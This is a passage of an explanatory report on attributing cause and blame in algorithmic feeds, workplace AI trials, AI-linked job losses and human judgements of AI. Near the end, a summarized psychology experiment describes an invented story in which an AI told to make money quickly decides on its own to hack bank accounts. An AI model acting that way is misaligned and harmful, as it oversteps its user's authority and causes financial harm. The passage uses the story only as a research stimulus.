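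Some of the "preference" left after the subtraction may be an earlier effect of the recommender. The control bot repeats what a person did while YouTube was already recommending videos to them, and the browsing records do not show which videos they reached through recommendations. The comparison is also with a viewer who follows recommendations blindly, so it shows little about what people would watch on a YouTube without them. The experiment establishes the narrower claim that heavy partisans would have watched milder videos if they had let YouTube choose.

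The finding also covers only YouTube's system as it was in early 2023, when the researchers ran their bots. YouTube had overhauled its recommendations in 2019, and by its own account the change cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild the older system, so their result can't refute the claim that it radicalized viewers.

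### What later audits compared feeds with

Audits published in 2025 and 2026 more often report a political lean. Most of them examined feeds from 2020 to 2024, so a recent paper may describe an older feed. The audits also compare feeds with different baselines, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) asked 1,639 American YouTube users in autumn 2020 to start from an assigned video while logged in to their own accounts. Some then clicked whatever interested them, and others followed a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people only when they could choose freely, which agrees with Hosseinmardi and colleagues about the importance of users. But the longer people kept clicking recommendations, the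 more the recommendations drifted towards moderately conservative videos, whatever the person's party. Both results can be true of one system, because moderately conservative videos are a step towards the centre for a far-right viewer but a step to the right for a Democrat.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) removed the user's past altogether. They sent bots with no viewing history into the news section of French YouTube more than 12,000 times between January and April 2022, before the first round of the presidential election. Each bot watched a random video for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four. The recommendations favoured creators who had made their names on YouTube over newspapers and radio stations, and disproportionately featured politicians of the far left and far right. The bots had no tastes that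 could explain this, but other people's tastes might. The system learns from what millions of viewers watch, so a party with a large and devoted audience would benefit. Figeac and colleagues describe their result as the starting distribution that the system presents, which is different from an estimate of what the system changes.

On X, formerly Twitter, the platform itself offers a comparison. Users can read the "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, or the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow with the newest first. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in the 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, operated each account in the character of one of 14 invented Americans and decided which posts to like and whom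 to follow. The researchers measured

amplification = (share of posts in For You ÷ share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 per cent of the Following feed and, after amplification of 23.3 per cent, about 18 per cent of For You. Left-leaning posts were not significantly amplified. The amplification of right-leaning posts was almost the same for left-leaning characters (22 per cent) as for right-leaning ones (24 per cent), whereas left-leaning characters should have seen fewer of these posts if the feed merely reflected what each user liked. By contrast, left-leaning characters saw 80 per cent more toxic posts in For You, while right-leaning characters saw no significant change.

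X influenced even the Following feed in this audit, because each account had chosen whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. That could hide part of the algorithm's effect.

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so it has no such easy baseline. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, therefore compared bots with each other. They trained some accounts on Republican videos and others on Democratic ones, and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more material from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more material from the other side than the Republican accounts did, largely attacks on Democrats. Adjusting for likes and other engagement did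 not remove the gap. Co-author Yasir Zaki said that the study documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent" (Dolan 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). Republicans may also have uploaded more of the kind of video that spreads easily.

A feed can also affect politics by leaving out political content. A team led by Mert Can Cakmak followed chains of 50 recommendations on YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, starting from clips about the South China Sea and Taiwan's 2024 election. According to Tubefilter (2025), the recommendations drifted towards entertainment and a more cheerful tone. An audit that counted only partisan videos would miss this drift.

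### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Audits with bots measure what a feed shows, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for that effect on people in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

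| Outcome, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
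| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Each figure compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Everything in the "on" column is statistically significant and nothing in the "off" column is, although the "off" comparison included three times as many people. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

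Removing the algorithm would not undo everything that adding it did, contrary to what the difference-making test would lead one to expect, because some of its effects carry over. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so these people would go on seeing them after turning the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not.

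During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Political attitudes did not detectably change. This does not show that the algorithm had no political effect, because removing a cause can miss effects it has already had. These users already had algorithmic feeds, and if the algorithm had earlier influenced whom they followed, that influence remained in both groups, so comparing them could not reveal it.

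Gauthier and colleagues did not study Meta's platforms, so their explanation of the 2020 result is a plausible conjecture. Even on X, unmeasured differences between users are another possible explanation. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences left the results much the same, but these people may also have had, for example, a stronger wish to control what they see.

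Users' choices about whom to follow also make it harder to decide whom to name as the cause. The random assignment shows that the algorithm affected how many people followed activists. But following an activist is a free and deliberate act, so on Hart and Honoré's principle it might seem to displace the algorithm as the cause of what the person reads next. Saying only that users choose whom to follow would be true of each person but wouldn't explain why the group changed.

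### Changing the ranking without the platform

Switching to an algorithmic feed changes several things at once. On X in 2023, the algorithm added posts from accounts people did not follow, raised the share of conservative posts and cut the share from news organizations by more than half. Comparing whole feeds does not show which of these changes caused an effect. To find out, researchers would have to vary them separately, but according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, real-world experiments on platform features generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare.

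In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on X without the company's cooperation. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans who used X, installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility, including support for partisan violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. After participants had browsed normally for three days, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down the feed for one group and adding extra ones for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

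On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler. Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the 2.1-point change with about three years of change in the American population. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The extension changed only the position or number of one kind of post, so the researchers can name a much more specific cause than "X's algorithm". By the proportionality test, "how prominently the feed shows hostile posts" is a better description of the cause, and it would apply to any platform's feed where the same change had the same effect.

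The experiment covered one week in an election summer. Participants used X on a desktop computer, at least 5 per cent of their feed was political, and the final survey came the day after the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found that the whole algorithm had no effect on hostility between parties, so a targeted change may have an effect that the ordinary feed does not.

Feeds also keep adapting while researchers alter them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that could change the ranking of at most one of the roughly 400 videos a platform served the average user each day. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 per cent and use at night by nearly 15 per cent, and some of the increase lasted for weeks. The researchers attribute this to the recommender adapting to the intervention. The people who ran the campaign set off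 the change, but an account that named only them would leave out the adaptation that made it large. Piccardi and colleagues' extension could have had a similar side effect, since X kept learning from what participants clicked.

### The changed instruction behind Grok's remarks

An output can sometimes be traced much more directly to a person's decision. When Grok's replies turned to South Africa in May 2025, users could see that something had changed but not what. A day later its maker, xAI, which by then also owned X, explained that somebody had modified the instructions that govern Grok's replies on X. The company said the change was unauthorized, broke internal rules and told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish the instructions from then on, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the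 clock.

The episode comes close to an experiment. The same chatbot answered similar questions about baseball before the change, during it and after xAI reversed it, and it brought up South Africa only while the change was in place. If the company's account is right, the instruction explains the remarks better than any interest Grok developed in South Africa. The model also contributed through how it applied a general instruction to particular questions, since whoever wrote the instruction presumably did not want the subject to come up in answers about sinus treatments.

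The remarks can be traced to an instruction but not to a particular person, since xAI did not name the employee. Many people suspected Elon Musk, who controls the company and had made similar claims about South Africa, but a shared opinion is no evidence of who edited a file. In February 2025, xAI had also blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. Two such changes within three months are better evidence about the company, which let one person rewrite a widely used chatbot's instructions unchecked.

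A feed is harder to investigate in this way because there may be no single sentence that explains its behavior. X has published its recommendation code, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify what the code does without the trained model and the data it runs on. They add that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from what the system is optimizing, so auditors can't find them by reading the code.

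### What "the algorithm did it" leaves out

Owners decide what a feed rewards. In the X experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists are good at provoking responses, a feed that favours posts with many responses will tend to promote those activists, even if nobody asked for more conservative posts. The owner's choice then explains why the feed favours posts with many responses, and the behaviour of users and activists explains why the result leans conservative.

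The age of the lean supports this reading. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, well before Musk bought the platform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) also mentions a study that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors on Twitter's algorithmic feed. Attributing the lean to Musk alone is therefore also too simple. But an owner who keeps an inherited lean has made a decision too, and by 2023 anyone running X could have known about the lean from published research.

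Owners also choose the default. X shows people the algorithmic feed unless they switch to the other one, and three quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using it when the study began. The claim that users prefer the algorithm therefore rests partly on a setting the company chose. Owners can also change what users watch. If YouTube's figures are right, its 2019 overhaul cut viewing of borderline videos by more than half. A researcher who looked only at users before and after the change might have concluded that their tastes had improved.

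These studies varied users, rankings and single posts, but none varied the owner. Researchers cannot randomly assign a platform to a different owner, and comparing X before and after its sale would mix the effects of Musk's decisions with those of everything else that happened in those years. The most useful evidence would be a dated record of every change a company made to its ranking and the reason for it. At present, a platform can alter its algorithm in the middle of a seven-week experiment without telling the researchers, who would then report the average effect of two algorithms as the effect of one.

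## Organizational research: AI as assistant, teammate, manager and reason for job cuts

Employers sometimes let researchers decide at random which workers get an AI system, a kind of experiment that social media companies rarely allow. These trials can show that something made work faster or better, but it is harder to tell what, because employers often change training, tasks or pay when they introduce an AI system. The same problem arises on a larger scale when companies cut jobs and cite AI as the reason.

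### Dividing a task between people and systems

Paul Leonardi, who studies organizations, treats human and material agency as distinct things that gradually interlock. Human agency is people's capacity to form and pursue goals, and material agency is what a technology does without anyone intervening, such as running a calculation. Leonardi observed engineers at an American car company who used a computer simulation in their design work. They chose to reorganize their work around the simulation, and the new way of working led to changes in the software. Based on this research, he predicted in 2011 that people who feel a technology is holding them back will change the technology, and people who see a chance to do something new with it will change their routines. If two departments use the same software differently, a researcher following Leonardi would look for the reason in what each department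 had done before.

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, use the term "conjoined agency" for the joint capacity of people and technologies to carry out an organization's routines. They distinguish four forms, based on whether people or technologies develop a routine's rules and which of them select its actions.

| Form of conjoined agency | Who develops the rules | Who selects the action | Possible example |
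|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | A spreadsheet for comparing suppliers |
| Arresting | People | The technology | Software that blocks payments above a set limit |
| Augmenting | The technology | People | A model that learns from old cases and recommends a reply |
| Automating | The technology | The technology | An agent that works out how to settle a complaint and settles it |

Murray and colleagues predict that the form of agency people share with a technology affects how much a routine changes at any one time and how well it responds to feedback over time. A payment limit, for example, stays the same until somebody rewrites it, but a learning system can change a routine without a manager ordering it. Researchers who treat every AI system as a tool would probably miss such changes, because they would look for a manager's decision to explain them.

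Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping, who study information systems, argued in 2021 that their field had wrongly assumed that only people act, while systems are passive until used. They proposed studying how people and systems delegate to each other, which means transferring rights and responsibilities for a task. Their theory predicts that results depend on how well each side's abilities, preferences and role suit the work it takes on, and on how the two coordinate. Svensson and Keller, in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, have since applied the framework to systems based on GPT models. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* adds that users judge whether a system kept to the goals, limits and permissions they gave it.

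Suppose customers become less satisfied after a company introduces AI in its support centre. Leonardi would ask how the workers came to see the system as a help or a hindrance. Murray and colleagues would ask whether the system had begun to choose the replies. Baird and Maruping would ask whether it received tasks it could not do, or returned them to people too late. None of these theories predicts the size of the effect, so researchers also need to measure it.

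### Trials of an assistant and a teammate

In early 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a four-week trial of an AI assistant on Taobao, its shopping platform. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe the results for 5,940 customer service workers who had been in the job for less than a year. About half of them, chosen at random, got the assistant, which suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send the suggestions with one click, edit them or ignore them. In Murray and colleagues' terms, the assistant is an augmenting technology.

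Workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Among workers with access, 17.9 per cent never used the assistant and 6.2 per cent used it in every chat. Overall, it contributed to about a fifth of chats, so the effect of access is smaller than the effect of use. Adjusting for actual use, Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant raised ratings by 0.184 points, about four times the effect of access. Workers who had access but never used the assistant showed no significant change, which suggests that access alone did little.

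An employer deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the smaller figure, since some workers will ignore its suggestions, while the larger figure is the one to use for estimating what the suggestions do. Both figures average over workers who reacted differently. Workers in the top fifth by previous ratings received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. They also spent more time away from each chat handling other chats, which suggests that the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served them well.

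Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, compared AI with a human colleague. They ran one-day workshops where staff of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real business needs in their own units. The published version covers 791 people in four groups. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a tool built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them.

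Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance. AI also had some of the effect of working with a colleague from another department. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI proposed more balanced solutions whatever their background.

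The AI's replies depended on what each specialist wrote, in ways that its developers and Procter & Gamble had not specified. This is a stronger reason for treating it as an actor than the fact that a person using it could match a pair, since a person with a good handbook might do the same without the handbook being a teammate. But the AI mainly improved the quality of the initial ideas, and people's judgement still mattered in choosing among them. The workshop lasted a single day, so it could not test whether an AI system would do what colleagues do over months, such as remembering an old disagreement or covering for someone who is ill.

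One of the researchers trained the people with AI for an hour in how to prompt the tool and gave them a document of recommended prompts. The comparison groups received only the refresher on the company's methods that everyone attended. The effect of 0.37 is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the training.

### When the employer redesigns the job

A later trial at Alibaba, in August 2024, changed workers' jobs by giving some of them an AI agent to supervise. The agent conducts whole conversations with customers and carries out the steps needed to solve their problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers. Alibaba classified 5.8 per cent of the chats, all routine, as suitable for the agent. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on these chats and handled the rest themselves, while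 the other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. A monitoring algorithm could transfer a chat from the agent to its supervisor.

Suitable chats were 16.8 per cent shorter in the treatment group, but their ratings were 0.412 points lower. Wang and colleagues then matched the agent's chats with similar ones that comparison workers had handled.

| What happened to the agent's chat | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating |
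|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.858 lower |
| Algorithm transferred it because the problem was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change |
| Algorithm transferred it because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.928 lower |
| Supervisor took over without a prompt | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.524 lower |

In these transfers, a system delegates to a person, and the results fit Baird and Maruping's prediction that coordination matters. Workers who took over from the agent for technical reasons repaired the damage. When the algorithm transferred chats only after customers were upset, workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other transferred chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation.

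The comparison of transferred chats is weaker evidence than the trial as a whole. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but the algorithm picked conversations that were already going badly. Matching on features such as the customer's history and the type of problem can't ensure that the comparison customers were equally annoyed, so some of the 0.928-point drop may reflect which chats the algorithm picked.

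Treated workers finished the chats the agent never touched 1.8 per cent faster than comparison workers, and received customer ratings 0.091 points higher for them. Because they had fewer conversations to conduct themselves, they switched away from difficult ones less often. The agent made this possible, but the effect also depended on Alibaba's decision to have the same people supervise the agent and handle the remaining chats. Wang and colleagues point out that the company could instead have had some workers specialize in supervision, which might have led to quicker rescues but would have lost this benefit.

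Alibaba also chose the pay rules. For chats suitable for the agent, it paid workers by the number of chats, whether they or the agent resolved them. For other chats, it added a bonus for quality. A supervisor therefore had little financial reason to win back an angry customer. The trial did not vary pay, so it can't show how much this mattered. The supervisor also remained responsible for completing the chat, which can leave frontline workers taking the blame for a system's failures.

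*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports another trial, with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganized production around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The first group found 44 per cent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, with the largest gains among the most successful firms, but its demand for labour did not change.

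Both groups had the same models and differed in what founders knew about where to use AI, so "AI nearly doubled revenue" would misdescribe the result. That knowledge would have been worth much less without the models. Because the design holds AI constant, it is good for studying managers but unsuitable for measuring what AI adds.

| Trial | What both groups had | What only the treatment group had | What the result describes |
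|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | The same job and standard support tools | Optional AI suggestions | Access, and with an adjustment, use |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, people working alone | The same task and a refresher on company methods | An AI tool, training and suggested prompts | The tool and training together |
| Wang and colleagues | Chats that only people could handle | An AI agent, a supervising role and algorithmic transfers | The redesigned job |
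| Kim and colleagues | AI models, credits and technical training | Case studies of reorganized firms | Managers' knowledge |

In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), 1,258 people made advertisements with AI agents in an experiment on how the personalities of the person and the agent combined. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests a protocol meant to keep teammates talking to one another while they share an AI tool, so that they don't each use AI separately and merge the results. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with content creation a notable exception.

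The division of labour between people and AI can also affect the workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial in which 40 sales agents dealt with 3,144 customers. In one condition, an AI chatbot did the repetitive work of finding interested customers, and the agents then took over to persuade them. Higher-skilled agents reported more motivation and freedom, while lower-skilled agents reported stress and lower morale. The review suggests that for some arrangements it may be more accurate to speak of AI "augmented by humans" than of humans augmented by AI.

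### What managers decide and averages hide

A trial usually compares workers under one set of managerial decisions, such as Alibaba's pay rules. Those decisions are either the same for everyone or part of the treatment, so they do not appear as separate causes. Ethnographers, who spend months or years observing and talking to people in a workplace, can record what managers decided and how workers responded.

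Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) studies an algorithm in the role of manager. Rahman followed freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years, using interviews, documents and observations as a registered user. The platform wanted scores that would tell freelancers apart more clearly, so it introduced an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret. Freelancers knew that the score affected their chances of getting work but not how to raise it. Some experimented, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their response depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had recently dropped.

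A trial that compared freelancers with and without the score might have found little average change in activity, because the two responses could cancel out. Researchers would also have attributed any effect to "the algorithm", but Rahman's account shows that much of the control came from the decision to hide the criteria, which managers could have reversed without changing the algorithm. Calling the algorithm the freelancers' boss would accurately describe their experience but leave out the people who designed the algorithm.

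In a 2022 study, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' first opinions and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the results into account in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating what the tool had flagged to what they could see and knew. The other two departments did not do this, and the tools added little to their decisions.

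Averaging across the hospital would make AI's effect on diagnosis look modest, when it was substantial in one department and small in the others. Questioning a tool also takes time, and hospitals influence how much time radiologists have. If a hospital buys a tool to speed up diagnosis and allows no time for checking it, doctors will probably ignore it or accept its results without thinking, and the schedule will be part of the cause either way.

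Ethnography can also help explain numbers that trials report but don't explain, such as the 17.9 per cent of Alibaba's workers who never used the assistant. Leonardi (2009), in *Why Do People Reject New Technologies and Stymie Organizational Changes*, found that people judge a new technology by what others tell them about it as well as by using its features. When the two do not match, people may reject the technology even if they favour the change it was meant to bring. A researcher could therefore ask what supervisors had told the workers who never used the assistant. Leonardi's study predates current AI and concerned engineers, so it can suggest questions about support workers but is not evidence about them.

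These studies lack a controlled comparison. Rahman could not observe the same platform with published criteria, and the three radiology departments differed in diseases and tools as well as habits. Ethnographers can identify a managerial decision that probably mattered, but measuring how much it mattered requires varying it. Alibaba could do so fairly easily, for example by giving half of the supervisors a bonus for the quality of the agent's chats.

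### Layoff announcements and payroll records

When employers say that AI has replaced workers, they are giving a causal explanation of their own decision. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. Employers know things that outsiders do not, such as which tasks a system has taken over, but they also have reasons to misstate the cause. "We are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "our sales are falling". Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because they fear a backlash.

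The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, the industries most exposed to it. It also reports that companies sometimes cite AI adoption to hide other reasons for job cuts. A commentary in The Globe and Mail gives the example of Amazon, which admitted that its cuts reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic. The commentary also cites a study that attributed fewer than 5 per cent of a year's US layoffs to AI adoption.

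Payroll records do not depend on what employers say. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five equal groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have stood at 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall was

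1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent.

The figure was 15 per cent in the July 2025 data. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 per cent.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Rates of leaving fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. This helps to reconcile the payroll data with the small share of layoffs that cite AI, since a company that decides not to advertise ten junior posts dismisses no one, and a count of layoffs would miss its decision. The Bank of Canada similarly found that the higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations since 2019 came mostly from difficulty finding work, not from more frequent layoffs or resignations.

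Canadian studies show less sign that AI is reducing employment. Mehdi and Frenette's (2026) Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, grouped jobs by their exposure to AI and by how well AI might complement them. It found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of group. Almost 90 per cent of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers, according to a Statistics Canada finding cited in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* finds that the slowing economy is clearly part of the reason young Canadians are having trouble finding work.

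In a euro area survey discussed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and services firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, which gives little support to the view that AI use leads to job losses. But some 7,000 French firms, in a survey described by Genre and Parpais for the same bank, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Both surveys record expectations, and a firm that is growing for other reasons may both buy more AI and expect to hire more people.

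Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the sample's total. The Canadian and American results could both be right if AI has so far mostly affected young people entering a few occupations.

### What an exposure score can and cannot show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues base their main measure of an occupation's "exposure" on ratings of how susceptible each of its tasks is to language models. Their second measure uses records of what people ask Claude to do, and separates requests that hand a task to the AI from those in which the AI works alongside a person. The researchers give every worker in an occupation the same score.

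Suppose two insurance companies each employ 50 junior claims clerks and stop hiring more. One has installed software that processes claims, and the other has lost customers to a cheaper rival. Their payroll records look the same, and their clerks have identical exposure scores, which indicate that AI could plausibly do some of the clerks' work. The scores do not show whether either company bought an AI system, what the system did or why the company stopped hiring.

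Exposure scores are still useful for ruling out other explanations. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell behind when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies, and when they allowed for remote work and for how sensitive an occupation was to interest rates. Employment growth among young workers was weaker in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI, but not in those where people mostly worked with it, a pattern that rising interest rates would not obviously produce.

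Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. It is unclear which figure is closer to the effect of AI. The lower one is closer if graduates' jobs suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

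The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, which could be due to chance, versus 13 points in the payroll data. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then declined before ChatGPT appeared. Their relative position had returned to its earlier level by November 2022 and kept falling, so a return to normal can't explain the whole gap.

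In 2025, Derek Thompson reported an earlier version of these results in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, whose title presents AI as the cause. The researchers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, call the patterns descriptive in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused them.

Some researchers study employers' decisions more directly. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured exposure to AI by occupation, firm and year from 2010 to 2023. They found that demand for labour fell in the more exposed tasks, and they used a model to separate direct replacement from the shifting of work elsewhere. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) examines business spending and finds that the businesses most exposed to advances in AI replaced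 each dollar spent on labour with about three cents spent on AI.

Unlike occupational scores, spending data show that a particular firm paid less for people and more for AI, but they don't show what happened to those people. *Payrolls to Prompts* notes that its results are compatible with rising overall demand for labour, for example if companies need more workers to deploy and maintain AI systems.

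### When "AI displaced workers" is a fair summary

If a support centre with 100 workers installs an AI system that saves a tenth of the time each chat takes, 90 people could handle the same number of chats. The company could dismiss ten people, or wait for ten to leave and not replace them. It could also keep all 100 and take on about 11 per cent more chats, or let workers spend longer with each customer. The system explains why the work needs fewer hours, but not which of these options the company chose.

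Some companies in the trials made other choices. The startups that learned where to use AI increased their revenue without changing their demand for labour. Alibaba's supervisors had fewer chats to handle and gave more attention to the difficult ones. If companies with the same system and the same savings treat their staff differently, "the system displaced the workers" leaves out the cause of the difference, which is the companies' choices.

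Sometimes nearly every employer would make the same choice. If a system can do a whole job at a small fraction of the wage and customers do not want more of the service, a company that keeps its staff will probably lose business to rivals that cut theirs. The system's availability is then a stable cause of the job losses, much as watch-time targets are a stable cause of feeds that keep people watching. In such an occupation, "AI displaced workers" is a fair summary if employers are really using the system for the work and would otherwise have kept or hired the people. Managers remain responsible for how they carry out the cuts, including how much notice and severance pay they give.

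The phrase is misleading when a company has not yet started using the system. An employer that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do them next year is acting on a forecast that may be wrong. An employer that cuts jobs to pay for data centres has made an investment decision, even if it mentions AI when announcing the cuts. And an employer that hired too many people in 2021 might have made the same cuts without any AI.

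Researchers can check some of this by comparing when a system took over particular tasks with when the cuts happened, and by seeing whether the company soon hires other people for the same tasks. Leonardi wanted to explain why people come to see changes at work as inevitable, so his research also suggests looking for moments when managers considered alternatives.

"Displaced" is the wrong word for young Americans in AI-exposed occupations, because most of those affected never had the job. Payroll data indicate that employers have hired fewer young people for work that AI can partly do, but it is still unknown how many employers did so because of AI.

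## How perceived autonomy and wording change judgements of cause and blame

A writer who says that AI is destroying jobs picks one cause out of several, and readers do the same when they decide whom to blame for a harm. Psychologists call this cause selection. Experiments suggest that it depends partly on how much an AI system seems to have decided for itself. Critics of AI journalism believe that it also depends on whether a writer makes the system the subject of the sentence, but the evidence for that is weaker.

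### The bank-hacking stories

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado describe five online studies with about 690 people from Britain and the United States. Participants read an invented story in which somebody or something hacks hundreds of bank accounts and millions of dollars disappear. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

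In the opening study, a user asks a general-purpose AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system works out by itself that hacking is the best way. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. Blame ratings were close to the causal ratings, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. Two further studies, with about 160 people each, varied who gave the instruction, how much it specified and who did the hacking.

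| Story | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking and the AI does it | 82.0 | 62.2 |
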